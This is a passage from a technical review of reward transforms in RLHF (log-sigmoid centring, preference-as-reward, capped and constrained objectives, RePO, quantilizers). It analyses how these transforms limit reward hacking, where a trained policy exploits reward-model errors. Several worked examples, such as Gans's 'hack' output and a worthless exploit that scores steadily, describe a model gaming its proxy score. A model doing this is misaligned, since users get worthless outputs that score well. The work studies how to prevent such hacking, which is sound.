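The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt. To control how strongly training favours good responses, they raise the middle factor to a power:

π_target(y) ∝ π0(y) · P(G = 1 given y)^(1/β).

The exact solution of KL-penalised training is proportional to π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β). The two match when exp(u(y)) = P(G = 1 given y), which means

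u(y) = log P(G = 1 given y).

That probability has to come from a reward model. If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, the score r could be the log-odds of "good", and u would be log σ(r). But Bradley-Terry scores come from comparisons and have an arbitrary zero, so "good" has to be defined relative to another response. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of that is σ(z), where z = r − r_ref, so u = log σ(z).

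The curve flattens because a probability cannot exceed one, so raising the score adds almost nothing once a response is almost certain to beat the reference. The derivation does not involve spread or an aversion to it.

When 1/β is a whole number, it can also be read as a number of independent judges. At β = 0.1, P(G = 1 given y)^10 is the chance that ten independent judges would all prefer y to the reference, so training aims at responses that would win all ten comparisons. A smaller β requires winning more comparisons, which makes small differences in probability near 1 matter again.

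Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Their centred scores are 4.60 and 6.91. With raw scores and β = 1, the gap of 2.31 points multiplies the odds of the second response by about 10. Under LSC the multiplier is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good answer, a reader would hardly notice the difference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model could reliably detect it. For a response with a 10% chance of winning, a gain of 2.31 points would raise that chance to 53%, and LSC would multiply its odds by 5.3.

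With several reward models, each property has its own target. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and the response, the probability that a response is good on both is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two LSC rewards. LSC therefore favours balanced responses over uneven ones with the same raw total, because once a response is almost certain to be good on one property, raising that score further cannot make up for failing on the other.

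### What the reference score decides

The reference score sets the target. If it is far above anything the policy produces, z is always very negative, log σ(z) is almost exactly z, and training is the same as with raw scores. If it is far below, every response is already on the flat part of the curve, where differences in score barely change the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues recommend a value that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and at which they believe the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

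To set a reference for each prompt in the helpfulness task, they sampled 64 responses to each training prompt from the base model, scored them, and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. They assumed the scores were normally distributed, so they could estimate any percentile as the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. When training for two properties at once, they used references below the 85th percentile, reasoning that the joint task is hard enough to keep the reward from saturating early. Using a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

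Even with a well-placed reference, LSC has no sharp corner. Its slope falls gradually, from 0.88 at two points below the reference to 0.12 at two points above it. If the base model's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of one, that range covers nearly all of its responses. Using (1/k) · log σ(kz) with a larger k sharpens the corner, and as k grows, the curve approaches min(z, 0), a hard cap at the reference. LSC is the member of this family with k = 1. The derivation from "good" implicitly sets k to that value by using the Bradley-Terry probability without rescaling it.

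### How far the target limits optimization

The derivation also yields a limit on how far training can change the policy. At β = 1, dividing the target distribution by the base model's gives

π*(y)/π0(y) = P(G = 1 given y) / P(G = 1).

The numerator is at most one, so no response can become more than 1/P(good) times as likely as it was, where P(good) is the chance that a random base-model response beats the reference. If P(good) is 0.2, the limit is five times. The KL divergence is the average log of the ratio of new to old probability, so it cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. With raw scores, the numerator would be e^r, which has no fixed upper limit.

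P(good) can differ from the share of responses that score above the reference, because a response that scores lower can still win a comparison. If scores are normal with variance 1 and the reference is at the 85th percentile, 15% of responses score higher, but P(good) is about 0.30. The limit is then a factor of 3.4, or 1.2 nats, and the 0.18 nats of divergence in the table is well below it.

The limit also applies to errors. If 1% of the base model's responses exploit the reward model, a limit of five means that at most 5% of the trained policy's responses do, whatever scores they get. This holds even if nobody has identified those responses in advance or knows where the calibration curve g turns down.

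Jessica Taylor proposed a limit of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016), as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if each action does some hidden, non-negative amount of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. A hard cap produces a quantilizer as β falls towards zero, because the probability of responses below the cap falls to zero while those above it keep their relative probabilities. A cap at the 85th percentile gives q = 0.15, so no response can become more than 6.7 times as likely. That factor equals 1.9 nats, the value that the hard-cap column of the table approaches.

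LSC at β = 1 resembles a quantilizer with a soft threshold, with P(good) in place of q. The main difference is that the designer can fix q but not P(good). A quantilizer uses only the ranking of responses, so q holds on every prompt, while P(good) depends on how far apart the scores are and therefore on the reward model's confidence.

A small β can greatly loosen LSC's limit. The largest possible ratio is 1/Z, where Z is the base model's average of P(G = 1 given y)^(1/β). By Jensen's inequality, this ratio is at most P(good)^(−1/β) when β is below one. For P(good) = 0.2, that bound is 25 at β = 0.5 and almost ten million at β = 0.1. How close the exact solution comes to the bound depends on the responses. If a fifth of them are certain to beat the reference and the rest are certain to lose, the ratio is five at every β. If nearly all have a 20% chance of winning and a very rare one is certain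 to win, training at β = 0.1 can make the rare one almost ten million times as likely. A rare exploit with a very high score is an example of this second case.

In the example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, raw training at β = 0.1 made a rare, overrated kind of bad answer almost universal. Using LSC with its reference at the good answers' score results in bad answers 1.5% of the time at β = 1, but 31% at β = 0.1. A hard cap at the same score keeps them at the base model's 1% for any β, because it gives no reward for the extra point that bad answers get by mistake.

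In practice β is small. Wang and colleagues trained their LSC models for helpfulness with values between about 0.02 and 0.14, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores. They needed the smaller values to reach the same divergence, since a saturated reward does not push the policy further. At β = 0.02 and P(good) = 0.2, the general bound is 80 nats, which rules out almost nothing, so the five-times limit is not what protected those runs. The slow growth in the LSC column of the table is a more likely explanation, because the push weakens as scores rise, even where no useful ceiling exists.

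### Preferences with a ceiling

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued for a bounded reward to address a different problem, that preference training tends to ignore its KL penalty. They defined the objective directly in terms of preference probabilities. The policy is trained to maximise the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus the KL penalty, where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, ordinary RLHF corresponds to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds.

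Log-odds have no upper bound. If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite gap in score, and the optimal policy then never produces y′, however large β is. Small samples are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y and three people chosen at random judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose y, in which case the data show a 100% preference. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, is vulnerable to this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has suffered less from it because reward models underfit in practice, which keeps their scores finite.

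Their remedy is to set Ψ(p) = p, so that a response's reward is its probability of beating a response from the comparison policy. PAR estimates the same quantity when it averages σ(z) over references from the base model. A base-model response beats another half the time on average, so the ratio π*(y)/π0(y) is at most e^(1/(2β)) and the KL divergence is at most 1/(2β). The KL limit is only half a nat at β = 1, but it is 100 nats at the coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used for PAR.

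Suppose there are two possible responses, the base model is uniform, and the first response is always preferred to the second. Each response is compared with itself half the time and wins half of those comparisons, so the first response's reward is 0.75 and the second's is 0.25. The exact solution gives the first response with probability σ(0.5/β): 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO gives it with probability 100% at any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained no language model, but they confirmed the pattern by gradient training on a problem with three actions and one observation of each pair, repeated over ten random seeds. DPO always ended on the single winning action, while the bounded objective stayed near the base policy when β was large.

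Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) turns the objective into a regression for training on recorded comparisons. For each pair, it takes the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the other, subtracts the base model's, and penalises the squared distance of the result from 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means the policy's odds should be about 148 times the base model's. This is stricter than a saturating curve, because a pair that overshoots the target is penalised as much as one that falls short by the same amount.

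### Holding the average at a threshold

A target can also apply to the policy's average score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two proxy scores, both of which compare the model's line with the one a person actually wrote. METEOR measures overlap in words and phrasing. The other score is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They measured true quality as the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap and three of diversity.

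First they trained on each proxy alone with no KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell in both cases, and they called the score at the turn the proxy point. The thresholds they went on to use were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then trained with constraints, attaching to each proxy a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. The weight rises while the average score is below its threshold and falls once the score has passed it. They compared several versions:

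| Version | What it optimizes | Condition on each proxy's average |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | the weighted sum of the proxies | at or below the threshold |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the base model | at or above the threshold |
| ξ-PPO | closeness to the base model | equal to the threshold |

Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher quality than ordinary training with a KL penalty, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. ξ-PPO kept its advantage when training ran three times as long. All-PPO, the method most like a cap, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability. In one All-PPO run, the weights and scores swung widely instead of settling at the threshold.

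These experiments bear on whether a target can work without risk aversion. For a single score r, the policy closest to the base model with an average score of θ is the base distribution multiplied by exp(λr), with λ chosen so that the average is θ. Training on the raw score with β = 1/λ gives the same policy. In the Gaussian case, this shifts the mean to θ and leaves the variance at 1. A policy that scores far above θ half the time and far below it the other half satisfies the constraint as well as one that scores steadily, so any gains from ξ-PPO did not come from penalising spread.

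A transform of each response's score could not have expressed the target for intent. Each response scores either 0 or 1, so capping the score at 0.48 only makes each success worth 0.48. To limit the share of successes to 48%, the cap has to apply to the average score.

For a single score, the threshold only selects a value of β, which could also be found by trying several. Part of the benefit here probably came from adjusting the balance between two proxies during training, whereas the ordinary runs kept a fixed weighting chosen from ten trials. The test of quality was also favorable to the method, because Moskovitz and colleagues built the measure so that overoptimization would occur on both proxies, used it to find the thresholds, and used it again to judge the results.

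*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. The threshold again comes from training without a KL penalty and plotting the outcome against a gold model, so the method still needs a trusted measure of quality.

### A cut-off on training pairs

The sharpest targets so far apply to pairs of responses in the training data rather than to single responses or averages. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on recorded comparisons without a reward model. The margin M for each pair is the policy's average log-probability per token for the preferred response minus the same average for the other response. The loss is max(γ − M, 0), so a pair contributes to the gradient at full weight while its margin is below γ and contributes nothing once its margin is above γ.

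An earlier method, SimPO, weights each pair by σ(k(γ − M)), which falls smoothly as the margin M passes the target γ. RePO is the limit of SimPO as k grows, just as the hard cap is the limit of a sharpened LSC, so varying k compares an asymptote with a cut-off in real training. Wu and colleagues ran SimPO on two models with k at 1, 3, 5 and 10. Performance improved with each increase and levelled off near RePO's, so SimPO's weak push beyond the target does not seem to have helped.

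The position of the cut-off mattered more. As γ increased from 0 to 1 across six values, the win rate rose and then fell, while the average margin kept growing. With γ = 0.4, the share of pairs beyond the cut-off rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400 of 467, so by then the policy was learning from fewer than half of the pairs. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training improved the results further. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the policy needs strong updates early in training and risks overfitting later.

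They also compared RePO with other methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a fixed competitor. The figures are percentage win rates, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | What happens as a pair's margin grows | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B, data ranked by a stronger reward model | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | push fades, never ends | 40.2 | 20.3 | 48.2 | 70.4 |
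| SimPO | push fades beyond γ | 43.8 | 30.2 | 55.6 | 72.4 |
| RePO | push ends at γ | 46.7 | 30.4 | 57.7 | 73.6 |
| SLiC-HF | push ends at γ, with a separate push towards preferred responses | 26.9 | 24.1 | 33.9 | 65.1 |
| IPO | policy pulled back beyond the target | 35.9 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 62.6 |

A bounded target is not enough for good results. SLiC-HF has the same kind of cut-off as RePO but trails it in every setting, and IPO, whose limit has the best theoretical support, beats DPO in only one of the four settings. The methods also differ in other ways, such as whether they correct for length and whether they refer to a base model. The effect of a cut-off is easier to judge when nothing else changes, as when Wu and colleagues added one to DPO. DPO's win rate rose from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma-2 and from 48.2% to 50.3% in the second Llama-3 setting.

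The margin is the policy's own log-probability gap, not a reward model's output. RePO's cut-off therefore limits how far the policy separates pairs that people or a reward model have already ranked, but it does not cap the score of a newly sampled response. RePO is also a less clear example of a bounded target than Moskovitz's thresholds because, like LSC, it combines a bounded target with an aversion to spread. The cut-off applies to each pair, so a policy with a few huge margins and many small ones has a higher loss than one with the same average margin spread evenly.

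### What a target throws away

The natural objection is that some responses above the target really are better. We would usually want a model to write proofs or poems that are more than just better than 85% of its current attempts, and a reward curve that goes flat at that point removes the incentive to produce the best work along with the incentive to exploit the reward.

In the Gaussian case, suppose the score is perfectly reliable, so that g is a straight line. A hard cap at the 85th percentile can then raise the average score to at most 1.56, however small β is, at a divergence of 1.9 nats. Raw-score training reaches 1.95 at the same divergence, so the cap gives up a fifth of the available improvement. LSC loses much less. At β = 0.1 it reaches 2.33 at 2.9 nats, 3% below the 2.40 that raw scores reach. A designer worried about lost quality therefore has good reason to prefer LSC's asymptote,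 while one worried about a rare exploit should choose the hard cap.

The usual reply to this objection is that a target loses nothing if it is set where scores stop carrying information about quality, which is true but requires knowing where that point is. When Moskovitz and colleagues set their thresholds 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower, as the objection predicts. When they set them 10% too high, the policy overoptimized. They could tell which thresholds were too low or too high because they had the true measure, and Wang and colleagues name this dependence as a drawback of the method. Wang and colleagues instead use the 85th percentile of the base model's scores, which doesn't require the true measure but can't be used to locate where g turns.

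Another option is to raise the target in stages: train to the first reference, sample from the new policy, set the next reference at the 85th percentile of its scores, and repeat. This recovers the improvement that a fixed target gives up, but it also removes the ceiling. Each round allows another increase of the same size, and after enough rounds the policy is as far into the range where the score is unreliable as training on the raw score would have taken it. Staged targets are safe only if the decision to run another round is based on something other than the score, such as fresh human comparisons.

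## Cases that separate the two effects

LSC and PAR both bend and level off. If a policy improves under either, the cause could be the penalty on spread or the lack of further reward at the top. To tell these causes apart, we need transforms that have only one of the two properties, and policies that differ in only one respect.

### Two tests for a transform

A transform sets a bounded target if it has an upper bound. It is risk averse wherever the Arrow-Pratt measure −u″/u′ is positive.

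| Transform | Upper bound | −u″/u′ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, r | none | 0 |
| Logarithm, log r (for r > 0) | none | 1/r |
| Hard cap, min(r, c) | c | 0 below c, undefined above it |
| Exponential, −exp(−ar) with a > 0 | 0 | a |
| LSC, log σ(z) | 0 | σ(z) |
| PAR, σ(z) | 1 | 2σ(z) − 1 |

The logarithm is risk averse everywhere and has no target. At β = 0.1, doubling a response's score multiplies its odds by 1,024, whether the score goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, and the logarithm's risk aversion depends on where that zero is set. Adding ten points to every score lowers the risk aversion for a response that originally scored 2 from 1/2 to 1/12.

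The hard cap comes closest to the opposite case. It is linear on each side of c, so spread in a policy's scores lowers its average reward only when the scores fall on both sides of c. For example, a policy that scores c − 1 or c + 1 with equal probability earns c − 0.5 on average, the same as a policy that always scores c − 0.5.

PAR is risk-seeking below the reference, and no choice of reference would fix that. The reason is general. Let u be an increasing function on the whole line that is not constant, and pick two points p < q with u(p) < u(q). The straight line through those points has slope m = (u(q) − u(p))/(q − p), which is positive. If u were concave everywhere, its curve to the left of p would lie on or below that line:

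u(x) ≤ u(p) − m(p − x) for every x < p.

The right side falls without limit as x decreases, so u has no lower bound. PAR never goes below zero, so it cannot be concave everywhere.

Fu and colleagues wanted a lower bound on rewards to steady the critic, the network that predicts rewards during training. Their guarantee on the variance of the returns it learns from requires every reward to lie between −1 and 1. If scores can be any real number, a transform that meets this requirement can't be risk averse everywhere. LSC is risk averse everywhere, but a terrible response can receive an arbitrarily large negative reward. The conflict disappears if scores have a fixed range, since even a straight line is bounded when scores can only run from −10 to 10.

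The same proof with the signs reversed shows that an increasing function that is convex everywhere and not constant has no upper bound. A transform with an upper bound must therefore bend downwards somewhere, so a target applied to individual scores always brings some risk aversion, though risk aversion can occur without a target.

An upper bound on the reward also doesn't necessarily stop optimization from pushing scores higher. *InfAlign* replaces each score with C, the share of the base model's responses that it beats, and notes that using log C as the reward recovers a known method for imitating best-of-n sampling. Log C cannot exceed zero, but with β = 1/(n − 1) and no tied responses, the exact solution is best-of-n sampling itself, which reaches higher and higher scores as n grows.

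### A rare hack

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with one prompt and three possible outputs. The proxy score is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is strongest in the rarest output.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
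| Hack | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The base model's average quality is 0.743. Score and quality correlate at 0.88 across its responses, so the score would look reliable in an ordinary check. But the calibration curve g rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then drops to 0.4 at the highest score. Gans shows that as β goes to zero, training on the raw score puts all the probability on the hack.

He does not consider caps. The capped rows below come from applying the exact solution to his numbers.

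| Transform | Outputs left as β goes to zero | Average quality | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strictly increasing transform | hack | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| Cap at 0.63 | hack | 0.40 | 3.91 |
| Cap at 0.62 | good answer and hack, 49 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Cap at 0.48 | all three, as in the base model | 0.743 | 0 |

The first row covers the raw score, the logarithm, the exponential, LSC and PAR, so risk aversion makes no difference in this limit. The improvement from 0.40 to 0.88 comes entirely from removing the reward for the last 0.02 points.

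Any cap above 0.48 and up to 0.62 gives the same 0.88, but a cap 0.01 above that range is worthless in the limit. A cap that is far too low only returns the base model, so if the location of the drop in g is uncertain, setting the cap too low does much less harm here than setting it too high.

The limit also overstates the cap's advantage. At moderate values of β, training on the raw score works well, and quality peaks at about 0.862 near β = 0.035, where the divergence is 0.60 nats. The cap at 0.62 reaches a quality of 0.876 at the same divergence. Training on the raw score gives lower quality than the base model only when β is less than about 0.008. In this example, the cap mainly protects against setting β too low, because lowering β never reduces quality under the cap.

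LSC barely helps here, even with its reference at exactly 0.62, because the three scores span only 0.16 points and its curve is almost straight over that range. Its best quality is 0.86 to two decimals, the same as with the raw score, but it reaches this at roughly half the β. LSC's curve was designed for scores that differ by several points, so it needs rescaling before it can act as a target on scores between 0 and 1.

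### A reliable exploit

To isolate the effect of spread, suppose a policy can attempt a task honestly or use an exploit. Honest work scores 3 or 5 with equal probability, because attempts sometimes fail. The exploit is worthless to the user but scores 3.9 every time. The policy chooses the approach but cannot control how an honest attempt turns out.

| Transform | Honest work, average reward | Exploit, reward | Higher reward |
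|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4 | 3.9 | honest work |
| Logarithm | 1.354 | 1.361 | exploit |
| Cap at 3 | 3 | 3 | neither |
| Cap at 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | exploit |
| LSC, reference 4 | −0.813 | −0.744 | exploit |
| PAR, reference 4 | 0.500 | 0.475 | honest work |

Risk aversion makes the outcome worse here. The logarithm has no target, so its penalty on spread alone reverses the small advantage of honest work. LSC ranks the exploit above honest work unless its reference is above about 5.4. PAR ranks honest work higher with the reference at 4 but the exploit higher with the reference at 3, where every score lies on the part of its curve that bends downwards.

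A cap at 3 favours neither option, because all three scores are at or above it. Any cap between 3 and 4.8 favours the exploit, because it reduces the reward for honest successes but leaves the reward for honest failures unchanged. In this example, a designer who set a cap in the middle of the score range to block exploits would encourage one.

How far this applies to language models depends on whether training can change the rates of honest successes and honest failures separately. In the exact solution, it can make the successes more common without making the failures more common. Suppose the base model uses the exploit half the time and produces each kind of honest response a quarter of the time. With the logarithm and β = 1, the exact solution multiplies each probability by the score. Honest work gets a weight of 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 and the exploit gets 0.5 × 3.9 = 1.95, so honest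 work is slightly more common. Smaller values of β favour it further. The exploit gains from risk aversion only to the extent that training raises or lowers honest successes and failures together, which seems likely when nothing in the prompt or the early part of an answer distinguishes them.

A harmlessness experiment by Wang and colleagues is a partial real analogue. When they trained on the raw score, the policy gave increasingly similar answers to different questions as it moved away from the base model. They grouped its answers by topic at a divergence of about 14 nats, and the only dominant theme was referring people to a professional. The content of this exploit was steady, but they don't report how much its scores varied. If the scores were also steady, a penalty on their spread would give training no reason to avoid the exploit.

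The same formula can give the opposite verdict if the uncertainty concerns the score itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over the reward that a response deserves. An imagined adversary shifts that distribution towards low rewards and pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is now the adversary's KL coefficient, which need not equal the one in policy training. This is the certainty equivalent under the exponential transform in the table, with a = 1/β.

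With a = 1, applying the formula to the spread of outcomes values honest work at 3.57 and the exploit at 3.9. The formula can also be applied to each response separately, using scores from several reward models. If the models all give the same score to each honest response, but half score the exploit at 1.9 and half at 5.9, the honest responses keep their average of 4 while the exploit's effective reward drops to 2.57. This kind of risk aversion penalizes unreliable scores, but it needs a measure of disagreement or uncertainty.

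### Splitting a gain into mean and spread

In most training runs a curve changes the average score and the spread together. The Gaussian case with the quadratic transform makes it possible to separate the two contributions exactly. Let the calibration curve be

g(r) = r − 0.25r²,

which peaks at a score of 2 and is back to zero at 4. For trained scores with mean m and variance s², average quality is

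(m − 0.25m²) − 0.25s².

The first part depends only on the mean and the second only on the spread, so changing them in either order gives the same split.

Training on the raw score with β = 0.25 gives a mean of 4, a variance of 1 and a quality of −0.25. Keeping β at 0.25 and adding a bend of a = 0.25 gives a mean of 2, a variance of 0.5 and a quality of 0.875. Of the 1.125 gain in quality, 1.0 comes from the lower mean and 0.125 from the lower variance. In this comparison, the lower mean therefore accounts for almost 90% of the benefit, even though the quadratic has the textbook shape of a risk-averse utility function.

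But a larger β also limits how far training goes. With β = 0.5, raw scores also have a mean of 2 and quality is 0.75, so the gain of 1.0 doesn't require a transform.

| Transform | β | Mean score | Variance | KL in nats | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 8.00 | −0.250 |
| Raw score | 0.488 | 2.05 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.749 |
| Raw score | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.750 |
| Quadratic, a = 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.875 |
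| Hard cap at 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.34 | 0.937 |

The last row makes it harder to equate narrowing with risk aversion. A hard cap at the peak of g is the most natural bounded target in this setting, and it narrows the scores more than the quadratic does, because scores collect near the kink, where the upward push stops. Both explanations therefore predict a narrower distribution of scores after training, so finding one does not show that an aversion to spread produced the improvement.

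The split also depends on the shape of g. With this gentle curve, removing all the remaining variance from the quadratic policy would add only another 0.125. If g instead dropped sharply at a high score, as it does in Gans's example, the mean and variance would no longer determine quality, which would depend mostly on the share of responses above that score.

### What a comparison holds fixed

The quadratic transform looks nine times as valuable at equal β as it does at equal KL divergence or equal mean score. All three comparisons are valid, but they measure different things. Matching β shows the effect of changing only the transform. At equal KL divergence, any advantage must come from making better use of the same amount of movement away from the base model. Matching the mean score isolates the value of a different spread, provided g is close to quadratic.

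Wang and colleagues matched policies on KL divergence. They ran each policy for 20,000 steps, which they judged enough for convergence, and used a rule of thumb to predict which coefficients would give similar final divergences. A stronger effective KL penalty alone cannot explain a higher win rate at the same divergence, but less spread, fewer responses at unreliable scores, or both still could.

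Fu and colleagues list a single KL coefficient of 0.005 for their main comparison and plot the methods against the number of training examples. That comparison is closest to the equal-β row, where the transform looks best. PAR's slope is at most one quarter, so its incentive is no stronger than the raw score's would be with a coefficient of 0.02. The raw score with a larger coefficient might therefore give part of PAR's advantage. In a separate set of runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate.

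Each method can also be compared at its own best β, which is perhaps the fairest comparison for someone choosing between them. In the Gaussian case, the raw score never exceeds 0.75, while the quadratic with a = 0.25 peaks at 0.879. But finding those peaks requires the true quality measure, and the three-output example suggests that a method that does well over a wide range of β may be more useful in practice than one with a slightly higher peak.

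With many prompts, a comparison must also control for how much training changes the model on each one. Suppose the base model's scores have a variance of 1 on each of two prompts, with a mean of 2 on an easy one and −2 on a hard one, and the reference score is 0 on both. This could happen if the reference is a stock reply that is easy to beat on the first prompt and hard to beat on the second. With β = 1, training on the raw score raises both means by one point, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.50 nats on each prompt. A hard cap at the reference puts nearly all the change on the hard prompt, where the mean rises by 0.89 points and the divergence is 0.41 nats. On the easy prompt, the mean rises by 0.02 points and the divergence is 0.002 nats.

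That shift can raise quality even if the reward model is accurate at every score, for instance if users care most about avoiding bad answers. The improvement can then be mistaken for reduced overoptimization. The shift isn't evidence of a bounded target either, because the logarithm, which has no upper bound, also gives low-scoring prompts more weight through its slope of 1/r. Setting each prompt's reference at a percentile of its own scores removes the effect from the exact solution in this example, since the two prompts' scores differ only by a constant. The effect can return in gradient training, because some prompts reach their references sooner than others.

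Shifting effort to hard prompts does not always improve learning. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses rewards of 0 or 1 and argues that prompts with intermediate pass rates give the strongest learning signal. It measures this signal by the divergence between the starting policy and the exact solution. At β = 1, the divergence is 0.12 nats for a prompt the starting policy solves half the time, 0.014 for one it solves 2% of the time and 0.007 for one it solves 98% of the time.

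However, the ranking depends on β. At β = 0.1, the figure is 5.9 nats for the 2% prompt and 4.3 for the 50% prompt, so the exact solution changes the policy more on the hard prompt. Sampling limits training on that prompt. All eight responses in a group fail the 2% prompt with 85% probability, and when they do, an algorithm that compares responses within the group learns nothing from them.

The training algorithm can also shift effort between prompts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several algorithms for binary rewards in effect maximise the average of a function h(t), where t is the probability of solving a prompt. The basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE has h(t) = t, so a given gain in t counts equally on every prompt. For GRPO, h(t) is close to arcsin(√t), whose slope is about 3.6 times as steep at t = 0.02 or t = 0.98 as at t = 0.5.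 GRPO therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves, whereas a bounded target would reduce effort on them. Two experiments that test the same transform can therefore get different results just because one uses GRPO and the other uses a different algorithm.

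## What the training experiments show

Most of the evidence on saturating transforms comes from two sets of training runs. Wang and colleagues compared LSC with the raw score over a range of KL divergences. Fu and colleagues later compared PAR, LSC and several other treatments of the score, mostly at a single KL coefficient. Both groups found large gains over the raw score. Neither group designed its runs to distinguish risk aversion from a bounded target, but some of the details are relevant to that question. They also suggest a third explanation for the gains, that a flattened reward keeps the training algorithm stable.

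### LSC against the raw score

The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on half of the human comparisons in two public Anthropic datasets. They used the other half to train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. For both LSC and the raw score, they tried eight values of β on helpfulness and six on harmlessness so they could compare policies at similar distances from the base model.

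The experiments used two judges. One was a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. Under this judge, a response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the base model's own responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a general language model, PaLM-2 medium, which chose between the trained policy's response and the base model's, eight times in each order. LSC had the higher win rate at every KL divergence under both judges. Their agreement matters because the larger reward model may have learned the same errors as the small one from the same data.

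LSC also reduced the two habits that raw-score training had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and referring people to professionals. Wang and colleagues counted the referrals by searching for seven words, including "therapist" and "lawyer".

In pairs of policies with roughly equal KL divergence, the LSC policy's sampled responses had fewer very high and fewer very low proxy scores than the other policy's. Risk aversion and a bounded target both predict this narrowing, as in the Gaussian case. The plots pool many prompts, so some of the narrowing may come from less variation between prompts rather than between samples for one prompt.

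Another of their plots is harder to explain. They grouped responses by proxy score and checked how the larger reward model scored each group. Overoptimization was milder under LSC, most clearly among the responses with the highest proxy scores. Under the exact solution, this difference can't occur on a single prompt, because a transform can't change the mix of good and bad responses at a given score. Either the two policies got their high scores on different prompts, or they learned different ways of getting the same score during gradient training. In the second case, part of the benefit depends on which behaviors the policy happens to learn, and those can't be predicted from the shape of u alone.

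Neither part of LSC helped on its own. Subtracting the reference score without applying a curve made no difference, as the exact solution predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference did worse than using the raw score. This uncentred curve is concave everywhere and has the same upper bound as LSC, so penalising spread in general was not enough to help. Unlike LSC, it is not centred on each prompt's reference score. This favours the bounded-target interpretation, but only mildly, because LSC's curvature is also concentrated around the reference. On a prompt where every score is far from zero, the uncentred curve therefore loses most of its risk aversion as well as most of its effect as a bounded target.

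Wang and colleagues also tested LSC without any policy training. They drew up to 191 responses from the base model and kept the one with the highest combined reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response counted as a success if it beat the base model's median on both. Summing the two LSC rewards did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. A strictly increasing transform of a single score cannot change which response wins, so this gain must come from how the transformed scores combine. Policies trained on both rewards showed the same advantage, even near the base model, where there was little overoptimization to prevent. Farther from the base model, the raw-score policies got worse and the gap widened.

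### Different treatments of the score at one KL coefficient

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. After one pass through the data, they tested each policy on AlpacaEval 2, where DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with the base model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. They also used MT-Bench, which scores answers in two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward scores, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward scores so far.

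| Reward | Formula | Limits on the reward | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | | | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | r | none | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardisation | (r − μ)/s | none | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
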